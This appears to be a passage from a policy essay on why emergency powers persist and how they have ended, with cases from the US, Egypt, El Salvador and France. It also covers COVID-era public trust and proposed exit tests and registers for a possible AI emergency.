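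A warning sign is strong evidence of a power grab only if governments responding honestly to a crisis rarely show it. The V-Dem data give a rough idea of how common some signs are. In 2020, about 35 percent of countries had emergency measures without a time limit, and most of those governments were not using the pandemic to seize power.

Suppose that one emergency in ten is an attempt to seize power, and that 90 percent of those attempts lack an end date, as do 35 percent of honest responses. Seeing no end date would then raise the probability of a seizure from 10 percent to about 22 percent. Now suppose that 60 percent of attempts involve a mass purge of judges, but only 2 percent of honest responses do. Seeing a purge would raise the probability from 10 percent to about 77 percent. Apart from the 35 percent, these numbers are invented, but a purge would still be stronger evidence than a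 missing end date if they changed substantially. Parliament would be justified in questioning the government over a missing end date, and in voting immediately to end the emergency after a mass purge without hearings.

The US government's actions towards AI companies in 2026 show that the signs can be hard to read. The June order against Anthropic's models had no end date, but the Commerce Department soon withdrew it. Judge Lin saw the Pentagon's designation of the company as a penalty for speech, but the D.C. Circuit read the motive differently.

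Unrelated measures would also be easier to disguise in an AI emergency than in a pandemic. Nearly every business and newspaper uses AI, so a minister could describe control over almost any of them as a safety measure. A legislature could require ministers to state what danger each emergency order addresses, explain how the order reduces that danger and specify what evidence would bring the order to an end. Hungary's ministers would have struggled to provide such an explanation for the ban on removing cash machines.

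## Why emergencies last, and how they have been ended

Few governments commit in advance to what evidence would lead them to end an emergency, and many emergencies outlast the crisis behind them. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known explanation in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Higgs argued that a government grows abruptly in a crisis because the public wants it to do something, and shrinks only partly afterwards. He called this the ratchet effect. In an interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), he compares the government after a crisis with what it would have been without one.

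Comparing public spending before and after a war can overstate the ratchet, the lasting increase caused by the war, because spending might have risen anyway. Suppose spending is 10 percent of the economy before a war, 30 percent at its height and 16 percent a decade later. If it would have reached 13 percent without the war, the ratchet accounts for three points of the six-point increase.

### How temporary powers take hold

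New agencies have staff and a mission to protect, and their work can continue even after they are abolished. In 1918 Congress created the War Finance Corporation to lend to war industries. After the war it financed exports and then farmers, until Congress wound it down. In 1932 Congress set up a close copy, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, to fight the depression, and its first chairman had run the original. Congress abolished the second agency in the 1950s but moved its small-business lending to the new Small Business Administration, which provided about $800 billion in pandemic loans from 2020.

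People who benefit from a measure also defend it. Writing for Econlib, Higgs cites New York City's rent controls, which began as a federal wartime freeze in 1943. The state took over the controls in 1950, and the city added a second system in 1969. About a million apartments now have regulated rents. To keep the system, the city council must find every three years that a housing emergency exists, meaning that no more than 5 percent of rental homes are vacant. The vacancy rate was 1.4 percent in 2023, so the shortage is real, but after eight decades the emergency controls are hard to distinguish from ordinary policy.

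Court rulings stay in force after the events that produced them. In 1927, when there was no epidemic, the Supreme Court cited *Jacobson*, its smallpox vaccination ruling, as its only precedent for letting Virginia sterilise a woman whom the state had labelled feeble-minded. States went on to sterilise tens of thousands of people under similar laws.

Finally, a crisis can change what people expect of government. Higgs argues that many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had changed their minds after fifteen years of depression and war. In the Employment Act of 1946, Congress made the federal government responsible for managing the economy in peacetime. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, Higgs considers the change in beliefs essential because a crisis alone does not produce lasting growth in government.

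The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in a separate Econlib article, objects that most of the growth in government would have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world. The figures in Higgs's own article also support this objection.

| Government spending, % of the economy | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1996 |
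|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 64.1 |
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 32.4 |

British public spending doubled across the First World War while Sweden's barely moved, which fits the ratchet thesis, but Sweden had caught up by 1960. Crises therefore seem to explain the timing of government growth better than its eventual size. The thesis is probably stronger for legal powers than for spending, because richer and older populations want more pensions and hospitals even without a war, but have no similar reason to want detention without trial.

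### Forty-seven years of the Iran emergency

The United States had 34 national emergencies in force in October 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), and about 50 in early December 2026. Published counts range from 48, in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, to more than 50, in The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise*. Nearly half of those now in force are more than ten years old.

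President Carter declared the oldest national emergency still in force in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, as Little (2025) recounts. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, extends it for another year on the grounds that relations have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. Both reasons are true, and the United States was at war with Iran earlier in the year. But neither has much to do with the hostages, and the second describes slow legal work over old financial claims.

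Most of the other emergencies also support sanctions under IEEPA. Presidents had declared 77 emergencies under that law by September 2025, and 46 were still in force, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* notes that until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency and had often told presidents to impose sanctions under the law. Sanctions fall mainly on foreigners, who have no vote, so few American politicians gain by opposing them. Emergency rule therefore affects most Americans' lives less than the number of emergencies suggests.

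Domestic emergencies are more worrying. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency declared after the 2001 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). In January he had extended his emergency over energy supply without further explanation (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Diamond, who works for an environmental law group, points out that agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open while the administration obstructed wind power, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. Goitein describes a similar case at the southern border, where Trump relied on the emergency to transfer hundreds of miles of land to the Defense Department weeks after announcing that the "invasion" was over.

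Legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin conclude that many emergency powers have come to give presidents nearly unlimited discretion, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). A president can renew an emergency with one signature a year, while Congress usually needs enough votes to override a veto to end one against the president's wishes.

### Egypt and El Salvador

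In Egypt the emergency applied to everyone. It began in October 1981, when Islamist soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat, and lasted until 31 May 2012. Police could detain people without trial, and special courts heard political cases. Hosni Mubarak's party controlled parliament, which kept renewing the emergency for up to three years at a time. In 2005 Mubarak promised to replace it with a counter-terrorism law, but never did. The emergency ended 15 months after a revolution removed him, when the last extension ran out and nobody renewed it.

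After that emergency ended, Egypt had two more nationwide ones, the first for about three months in 2013 and the second from April 2017 to October 2021. Within days of the announcement ending the 2017 emergency, parliament voted to widen the president's powers under the counter-terrorism law.

El Salvador's state of exception is the hardest case for critics of long emergencies, because it is popular and crime has fallen sharply. Gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022. The Legislative Assembly then suspended several rights for 30 days, including the right to a lawyer on arrest, and raised the time detainees could be held before seeing a judge from three days to 15. It had renewed the measure more than 45 times by spring 2026. By then police had arrested more than 90,000 people, in a country of about six million. President Bukele has acknowledged that thousands of them were innocent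 and says they were released. Human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody.

El Salvador's official homicide rate was 103 per 100,000 people in 2015, about 18 in 2021 and 1.9 in 2024. Much of the fall came before the emergency, but the rate then dropped by roughly another 90 percent. Official figures leave out people killed in clashes with the police, but including them would not change the overall trend. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, and polls have repeatedly found large majorities in favour of the measures. However, in a 2025 poll by the Central American University, about six in ten people thought that criticising the president could get them into trouble, so some may be overstating their support.

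Low crime has not ended the emergency. The government can cite a low murder rate as evidence that the powers are working, and could cite a rising one as evidence that it needs them more. No result would be a reason to end the powers unless the Assembly had set that condition beforehand, such as a year with a homicide rate below a given figure.

### France from the 2015 attacks to the 2017 law

An emergency can also end in name only, because its powers have moved into ordinary law. This is called normalization, and France did it in stages.

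Terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. The government could keep it in force for only 12 days without parliament's approval. A week after the attacks, the National Assembly voted by 551 to 6 to extend it for three months and strengthen the emergency powers. Police could search homes without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could order people to stay at home for up to 12 hours a day. Within weeks, he had used that power against about two dozen climate activists ahead of the Paris climate conference.

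By January 2016 the member of parliament leading the Assembly's oversight of France's state of emergency thought most of its benefit had passed, because suspects had taken precautions. Parliament extended it twice more. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced it would end on 26 July. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week parliament had extended the emergency for six months. Two further extensions took it to 1 November 2017. Police had by then carried out more than 4,000 searches, and the interior minister had confined more than 400 people.

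Before ending the emergency as promised, President Emmanuel Macron's government passed a security law to replace it. The Assembly approved the law by 415 votes to 127.

| Emergency power | Version in the 2017 law |
|---|---|
| House arrest on the minister's order | Confinement to an area at least as large as a municipality, for up to 12 months in total |
| Searches without a judge | Searches that a judge has authorised |
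| Closing many kinds of meeting place | Closing places of worship that incite terrorism, for up to six months |
| Zones where officials could restrict movement | Security perimeters around places or events at risk of terrorism |

These versions are narrower, and each applies only to terrorism. Parliament set them to expire at the end of 2020, extended them by seven months, and made them permanent in July 2021. Defenders can fairly say that parliament tested the powers, trimmed them and voted on them several times. But members compared the 2017 law with the emergency, which made almost any replacement look moderate. Compared with the law before the attacks, the 2017 law gave the executive new control over people whom no court had convicted. Hungary's parliament went further and turned decrees from successive states of danger into ordinary statutes.

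### Powers that governments gave back

The ratchet does not always hold. The United States stopped rationing petrol the day after Japan's surrender in August 1945 and closed the War Production Board in November. Price controls lasted longer. The National Association of Manufacturers spent about $3 million campaigning against them in 1946. Congress let them lapse that summer and then restored a weaker version, and ranchers kept cattle off the market until shops ran out of meat. Truman lifted price controls on meat in October. In November, days after his party lost both chambers of Congress, he ended nearly all the remaining controls. Federal spending fell from about $93 billion in 1945 to $30 billion in 1948. Rent control survived, as did the wartime system under which employers deduct income tax from wages.

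The Senate took on forgotten emergencies in 1973. During the Vietnam War, senators had learned that old emergency statutes might let a president keep paying for troops after Congress had cut off the money. A special committee, led jointly by the Democrat Frank Church and the Republican Charles Mathias, searched for such laws, partly with an Air Force computer that held the whole US Code. It found about 470 provisions and four emergencies still in force:

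- Roosevelt's over the banks, from 1933;
- Truman's over Korea, from 1950;
- Nixon's over a postal strike, from 1970;
- Nixon's over the balance of payments, from 1971.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on the four national emergencies then in force, effective September 1978. But Congress made exceptions, and presidents still renew part of the Cuba embargo every year under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Carter declared the Iran emergency just 14 months after the old powers ended.

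After 2008 the US government sold its bank shares quickly. The Treasury had invested about $205 billion in 707 banks through its main programme. It set the dividend on its shares to rise from 5 to 9 percent after five years, and in February 2009 Congress restricted bonuses at rescued banks. Bankers were soon eager to leave the programme. In June 2009 the Treasury let ten large banks repay $68 billion, and it sold its last ordinary shares in Citigroup in December 2010. By contrast, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are still in conservatorship. Their shareholders also wanted the conservatorship to end, but the Treasury profited from it, and there was no agreement on what should replace the two companies in the mortgage market.

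The US public health emergency over COVID-19 took longer to end because people depended on it. States had received extra Medicaid money on condition that they removed almost nobody from the programme. In December 2022 Congress gave that arrangement its own end date, separate from the emergency's. A month later the Biden administration announced that the emergency would end on 11 May 2023. House Republicans voted the next day to end it at once, but the administration kept to its date, which gave hospitals more than three months to prepare. Even so, states went on to remove more than 25 million people from Medicaid, most of them over paperwork rather than because officials had found them ineligible.

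### What the reversals had in common

| Case | Visible end to the threat | Cost to those holding the power | Organised opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price controls | Yes, Japan's surrender | High, with empty shops and a lost election | Manufacturers and ranchers |
| Emergencies ended in 1978 | Mostly, since the bank runs, the Korean War and the strike were over | Low | A bipartisan Senate committee |
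| Bank shares | Yes, markets recovered | Moderate, since the rescue was unpopular | The banks themselves |
| COVID-19 health emergency | Partly, as deaths fell | Moderate | House Republicans |
| Iran emergency (continues) | The hostages came home, but hostility remained | Very low | None with much influence |
| El Salvador (continues) | Homicides fell, but the government credits the powers | Low, since the measure is popular | Weak |

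An organised opponent appears in all four reversals and in neither of the emergencies that continue. A visible end to the threat helps, but the release of the hostages shows that it is not enough. The burden of keeping an emergency in force mattered less than one might expect, since the four old emergencies placed almost none on presidents and Congress ended them anyway. Six hand-picked cases cannot settle what ends an emergency, and an opponent may grow stronger because the threat has faded.

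The sanctions emergency that Ronald Reagan declared over apartheid in South Africa in 1985 ended by a different route. The next year Congress passed its own sanctions and listed what South Africa had to do before a president could lift them, such as freeing Nelson Mandela and legalising banned parties. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush found that South Africa had met the conditions and ended the sanctions and the emergency the same day. The conditions gave both sides a public test to argue about, but Bush was keen to lift the sanctions, so the case does not show that such conditions would bind a reluctant president.

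### A procedure for ending an emergency

The legislature could require the following steps when it first approves an emergency, and assign an auditor outside the executive to check them.

1. **Name the exit test.** The declaration states what evidence would end the emergency, and who measures it.
2. **List every measure.** Officials keep a public register of orders, waivers, contracts, secret letters and databases, with classified details in an annex for legislators. Anything missing from the register after 30 days lapses, so that nobody has to search the statute book decades later.
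3. **Give each measure an end or a place in ordinary law.** Most should stop with the emergency. Some need a few months' notice, as Medicaid did. If ministers want to keep one, they introduce a separate bill and explain how it changes the law as it stood before the crisis, which would have made France's debate in 2017 more honest.
4. **Delete the data.** France's Constitutional Council objected in December 2016 that the law set no time limit for keeping some data copied in emergency searches, even when it had led to no finding of an offence. An auditor should certify the deletion, including backups and copies held by contractors.
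5. **Publish a review.** Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry to begin within 60 days of an emergency's end and to report within 360. The inquiry into the 2022 protests found that the government had met the legal test. The courts later disagreed, and the published evidence lets the public judge both views.

For an AI emergency, the register might look like this. The entries are invented.

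| Measure | What happens at the end |
|---|---|
| Order taking a model offline | Ends once an independent test confirms the repair |
| Duty to report thefts of model weights | Goes to the legislature as a separate bill |
| Waiver letting hospitals buy security software without a tender | Ends after 90 days' notice |
| Government copies of a company's weights | Deleted, with an auditor's certificate |
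| User records collected to trace an attack | Deleted, apart from evidence in open court cases |

Deletion is harder with AI than with paper files. If an agency has trained its own model on the user records, erasing the records does not remove what the model learned from them. The agency would have to delete or retrain the model too, so the register should record what officials did with the data.

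### When the danger does not go away

Setting a test for when the emergency ends is the hardest step for AI. Past emergencies could end with events such as Japan's surrender or the recovery of bank shares, but copies of a dangerous model's weights could circulate indefinitely. Later models may also make the same abilities cheaper and more widely available. If the emergency ends only when AI no longer poses a serious danger, it could become permanent even if officials apply the test honestly.

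A better test for ending an emergency would be based on a particular incident or the state of the country's defences. An emergency over an escaped model could end once the developer has shut down every known copy and investigators have found no new activity for a month. One over weak cryptography could end once banks, hospitals and ministries have replaced their vulnerable systems. Any remaining danger would be lasting, and ordinary law should govern lasting dangers, as it does road safety and nuclear power.

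AI could also remove one of the pressures that ended earlier controls. In the 1940s the US price-control agency needed tens of thousands of paid staff and many more volunteers to check shops, and Congress had to keep funding it. A government that used AI to read company records or watch for banned software could enforce its rules with a small office. Taxpayers would hardly notice the expense, so legislators would have less reason to ask whether the emergency was over.

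## Keeping public trust and compliance

Past governments could not enforce emergency measures this easily, so the measures worked mainly because people chose to comply. In spring 2020, visits to American shops and other consumer businesses fell by 60 percentage points. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compares similar businesses on either side of the borders of areas under shutdown orders, and attributes only 7 of those points to the orders. Customers had started staying away before the orders, especially where more people had died from COVID-19.

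An AI emergency might lack visible warnings, leaving people to rely on the government's account of the danger. Officials could ask businesses to stop using a popular model, or thousands of people to delete copies of its weights, because of a danger nobody outside a laboratory has seen.

Researchers measure trust in government, in experts and in other people separately, because someone may distrust ministers but believe the scientists who advise them. Trust in other people matters because staying at home seems pointless to someone who expects the neighbours to ignore the rules.

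### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated infections per head in 177 countries up to September 2021. They adjusted for conditions that governments cannot easily change, such as altitude, season and national income, and then tested whether 28 measures of health care, government and society were linked with infections. Official scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful link, but countries with more trust in government and in other people had fewer infections. If the link with trust is causal, raising every country to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by about 13 percent, and raising trust in other people to Denmark's level would have cut them by about 40 percent.

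These results are correlations. Bollyky and colleagues tested each measure separately, and countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more corruption and income inequality, so something else may explain the link between trust and infections. It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. More trusting countries vaccinated more people, but of the three factors tested, only low corruption was linked to a larger drop in people's movements.

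Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2021), in *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines*, came closer to testing cause and effect by surveying the same 51,600 British adults repeatedly from April to June 2020. When someone's confidence in the government rose, that person reported slightly better compliance in the next survey. Changes in compliance did not predict later confidence, so compliance probably did not influence confidence. However, the participants were volunteers who rated their own compliance, and something else, such as changing fear of the virus, could have affected both confidence and compliance.

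In the same survey, happier and better-informed people also reported higher compliance, but when someone became happier or better informed, their compliance did not improve afterwards. This suggests caution about studies that question people only once, since they cannot track such changes.

### Early support for leaders and how it faded

Leaders often gain support at the start of a crisis, however good or bad their policies are. Political scientists call this the rally-round-the-flag effect. During the first 120 days of 2020, world leaders gained 14 points of approval on average and US governors 15 to 20, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *COVID-19 shapes approval of leaders* (2020).

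The British Academy combined 17 surveys and found that trust in Britain's political leaders rose in March and April 2020 but was back to its earlier level by October. *‘Rally round the flag’* (2021), which followed panels of voters in Austria and France, reports a strong rise in trust in Austria that faded quickly and no rise in France. This may be because Austria's opposition parties backed the government's measures immediately while the French left never did, but two countries are too few to tell.

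Governments therefore tend to ask for their broadest powers when the public is least inclined to question them. A renewal vote six months later, like Britain's, lets legislators decide after much of the rally in public support has faded. Popularity is also poor evidence that a measure respects rights, as El Salvador shows.

Trust can recover if a government gets results. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* found that trust in England was lowest in the winter of 2020, when cases were highest, and peaked the next spring as vaccination spread and restrictions eased. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply*, an Australian survey, found that trust in government was linked most strongly to whether people thought the government was effective, and less strongly to fair policing and worries about lost freedom. This is also a correlation, and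 people who already trust a government may judge it more kindly.

### When Dominic Cummings broke the rules

On 22 May 2020 British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled 420 km during lockdown to a family estate with his child and wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Scotland's chief medical officer had resigned in April after visiting her second home. The government defended Cummings, and he kept his job.

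Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people, collected between 24 April and 11 June. In England, confidence in the government fell clearly from the day of the reports and had not recovered by mid-June. People in Scotland and Wales, who were rating their own governments, showed no similar drop. Confidence in the health service did not fall either, so the drop in England was not just part of a general pessimism.

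These comparisons suggest that the affair was a likely cause of the drop, though they are weaker evidence than an experiment. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) suggested that it was a "last straw", because trust was already lower in England. The evidence on behaviour is less clear. Compliance was already falling in all three nations. It fell faster in England after 22 May, but England was also lifting restrictions sooner.

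### Trust in American scientists

In April 2020, 87 percent of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's interest. The figure fell to 73 percent in 2023 and was 77 percent in October 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*. Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose confidence dropped by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. In October 2025, 65 percent of Republicans and 90 percent of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence.

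The choice of starting date affects how bad this looks. The figures for medical scientists, from Pew Research Center (2026), go back to 2016.

| Confidence in medical scientists | A great deal | A fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 24% | 60% |
| January 2019 | 35% | 52% |
| April 2020 | 43% | 46% |
| December 2021 | 29% | 49% |
| October 2023 | 25% | 53% |
| October 2025 | 29% | 50% |

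Confidence in medical scientists peaked in April 2020, probably raised by the same rally that helped politicians. More people had a great deal of confidence in them in 2025 than in 2016, although the share with at least a fair amount fell from 84 to 79 percent. Confidence in all eight groups that Pew asked about fell between 2020 and 2023, so pandemic advice cannot be the only cause.

Trust in federal health agencies has fallen more recently. About three quarters of Americans trusted the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2024, but only about six in ten did in February 2026. The pandemic emergency had ended by 2024, so this decline probably has other causes. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) reports much more public confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their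 leaders.

### Masks and schools

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks did not protect the general public, but that health workers needed them. Many people found those two claims hard to reconcile.

On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public places where keeping a distance was difficult. It explained that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, which was a good reason to change the advice. But in June Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, acknowledged that fear of shortages had also influenced the earlier advice. Officials could have said from the start that they did not know how well masks protected the public and that hospitals needed them first.

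Officials also claimed too much certainty about vaccines. In July 2021 President Biden said that vaccinated people would not catch COVID-19. Six days later the CDC advised them to wear masks indoors again in much of the country, because some were catching and spreading the Delta variant. The vaccines still protected strongly against severe illness, so a more modest claim would have remained true.

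Nearly all American schools closed in March 2020, when scientists knew little about how Covid-19 affected children. Denmark reopened schools for younger children in mid-April, but many large American districts taught remotely for most of the next school year. Researchers including Thomas Kane of Harvard studied the test scores of 2.1 million pupils. Pupils whose schools taught mainly in person in 2020–21 lost about a fifth of a year of maths learning, while those who stayed at home for most of the year lost about half a year. Districts that stayed remote may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

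Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections open schools would cause, but deciding how much lost learning to accept to prevent them was a value judgement. Officials often presented that judgement as following the science. Francis Collins, who ran the NIH during the school closures, said in 2023 that people in public health had put infinite value on saving a life and none on avoiding disruption to everyone else.

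The public also did not always know who had influenced the choice. The CDC's February 2021 guidance on reopening schools included wording suggested by a teachers' union. Consulting teachers was reasonable, but the public learned of the union's role only months later, from emails that a campaign group had obtained.

### *In Covid's Wake* and its critics

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, points out that pandemic plans written before 2020 had rated the evidence for many restrictions as weak and had warned about the costs. Macedo and Lee argue that governments adopted the restrictions anyway, without seriously weighing those costs. They also compare American states and find that states with longer restrictions did not have clearly lower death rates before vaccines arrived.

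Macedo and Lee also accuse experts and officials of shutting down debate. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting vulnerable people while others resumed normal life. Collins wrote to Fauci that it needed a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal.

Critics of the book reply that comparing states gives only weak evidence of whether distancing worked. Most people stayed at home voluntarily, as Goolsbee and Syverson found, so behaviour differed less between states than the rules did. A 2023 study of US states, also led by Bollyky, linked mandates to lower infection rates and vaccination to lower death rates. Australia and New Zealand kept infections rare until most adults were vaccinated and had very few excess deaths, though both are islands that could close their borders. Critics add that the declaration never explained how to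 protect older people who lived with younger relatives or depended on them for care.

The critics have the better case on distancing, but Goolsbee and Syverson's result also supports Macedo and Lee's doubts about how much the legal orders added. Macedo and Lee make a stronger case about how officials made and defended their decisions. A measure can save lives even if the government misleads people about the evidence for it, but the government may then find the next emergency measure harder to justify.

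### Trust after the bank rescues

The 2008 rescue law and the Federal Reserve's loans helped banks while many families were losing their homes. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with high confidence in banks fell from 41 percent in 2007 to 22 percent in 2009. The share who rated the Federal Reserve's work as good or excellent fell from 53 percent in 2003 to 30 percent in 2009. Trust in the European Central Bank also fell during the euro crisis that followed.

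We cannot use these figures to separate anger about the rescue from the effects of the recession, in which US unemployment doubled. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2011 that confidence in governments and banks had fallen most in countries where unemployment had risen most. The same pattern was much weaker among American states. The federal rescue applied to every state, so differences between states mostly reflect the recession. Because the pattern was weak, a national cause such as the rescue may also have lowered confidence, but that cause could instead have been the crash itself or the banks' own conduct.

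In a late 2008 survey by the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, 80 percent of Americans said the government's intervention had made them less confident in financial markets. This is the most direct evidence against the bank rescue, but people are often wrong about what changed their minds, and nobody can observe how much trust would have survived if the banks had collapsed.

Many people did not know who was responsible for the rescue programme. In a 2010 Pew survey, only 34 percent knew that it had become law under President Bush, while 47 percent thought it had become law under President Obama.

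### Who Americans trust to manage AI

In 2026 most Americans doubted both the government and the companies, but more of them wanted the government to have the last word.

| Question | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that they will regulate AI effectively (government) or develop it responsibly (companies), February | 67% | About 60% |
| Should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, June | 49% | 16% |
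| Trusted more to judge whether a model is safe, June | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

The February figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and the June figures from *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026). Verasight ran its poll on 18 and 19 June, while Anthropic's models were offline. Asked who could better judge a model's safety, 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, but 80 percent supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system.

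Company leaders would struggle to reassure the public. In September, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well and 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of it, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

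Trust in the government also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2026, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. If a president declared an AI emergency, the other party's voters would probably be the most suspicious. But general polls are a weak guide to what people would do in a crisis, since they might rally behind even an unpopular government.

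### Four rules for officials

Officials should publish how uncertain they are, even though this can reduce compliance. In an experiment with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

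This rule is harder to keep when the evidence about what a model can do has to stay secret. Secrecy can also hide a government's own failings. In *The Politics of Covid-19*, Newton describes confidential British pandemic simulations, including one in 2016, that all found serious failings in the country's plans. Officials in an AI emergency could state publicly what harm they fear, how confident they are, and who has checked the evidence. Independent experts with security clearance could confirm that the public statement matches the secret evidence. The agencies' career scientists may be the best people to present the statement.

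The government should also name the person who made the value judgment. A minister might announce that testers estimate a 5 percent chance of serious harm, and that the minister has decided this justifies taking hospitals' AI software offline for a week. Voters would then know to dispute the estimate with the testers and the decision with the minister. No study described here tested this rule directly, so it rests mainly on the school closures and the confusion over the bank rescue.

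When advice changes, officials should explain what they have learned and whether the earlier advice was wrong. In England, trust fell when the government contradicted itself or departed from scientific advice. Changing course can still be the right decision, as it was when the FDA reversed its position on hydroxychloroquine. With AI, reversals could come within days, because someone may find a way around a model's safeguards soon after officials call the model safe. If officials said in advance what would change their advice, such a reversal would look less like incompetence.

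Finally, officials must follow their own rules, and the Cummings affair is the best evidence for this. If the government takes a model away from the public but lets its own agencies keep using it, the order should state the exemption and the reason for it, because people will resent it more if they learn about it from a newspaper.

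## Whether an intelligence explosion would justify crisis government

Many of the calculations above assume that AI progress speeds up tenfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how that could happen. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Once AI does all AI research, each better model adds research labour, but each further advance takes more labour than the last. The returns to research effort, called *r*, measure which effect is stronger. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation.

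Progress might not speed up this much, because researchers need computing power for experiments, a large training run can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, so it is reasonable to plan for a tenfold pace but not to predict one. The estimate also implies some warning. Eighteen months is long enough to pass a law, provided companies have to report how far they have automated their research.

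### Why Posner and Vermeule expect the executive to lead

*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, a 2009 paper by the law professors Posner and Vermeule, compares the US responses to the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. It takes up an idea from Carl Schmitt, a Weimar-era German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on a danger that few voters are complaining about. Once it has begun, they have a reason to act but are too numerous and too tied to procedure to manage it. So the executive acts first, usually under an old statute, and then asks for new powers. Posner and Vermeule say Congress grants most of what the executive asks for, but not all.

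In September 2001, the White House wanted authority to use force to "deter and pre-empt terrorism" in general. Congress authorized force only against those connected with the attacks. But the law did not settle whether the government should treat al-Qaeda members as criminals or as military enemies, and President Bush decided that himself. The 2008 financial rescue law likewise left the Treasury to choose between buying bad assets and buying shares in banks.

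Posner and Vermeule rely on a reading of Schmitt by the political theorist William Scheuerman, who explains why faster change should make this worse. Legislatures write general rules for the future, courts judge what has already happened, and the executive deals with the present. When society changes quickly, rules go out of date sooner, so legislatures give officials wide discretion to keep up. Scheuerman sees this as a threat to liberal democracy. In an interview with Stern (2011), Vermeule also named the increasing rate of change as one reason power has moved to the presidency, but he said that many people worry too much about tyranny.

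Adrian Vermeule is calm about crisis government because he and Eric Posner think politics restrains presidents more than law does. In their 2010 book *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that politics and public opinion "at least block the most lurid forms of executive abuse" (quoted in a Law & Liberty review). After 2001, they note, Bush claimed a constitutional power to override statutes, but he made no such claim in 2008. They attribute the change mainly to his loss of popularity and credibility.

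This argument needs two premises, that legislatures cannot act in time and that public opinion can. The record only partly supports the first. Congress authorised force three days after the 2001 attacks, and South Korea's parliament voted down martial law within hours. Posner and Vermeule can reply that Congress mostly edits the executive's drafts. But Congress sometimes legislates before the worst of a crisis. In July 2008 it passed the law that officials used less than six weeks later to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

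Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, argues that the executive does not govern alone and that law and politics restrain presidents together. When the law requires a president to ask Congress for a vote, public anger can affect the outcome. In September 2008, Treasury Secretary Paulson went down on one knee to Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, because he needed money and legal authority that only Congress could give. Congress later used spending bills to stop President Obama from emptying Guantánamo Bay.

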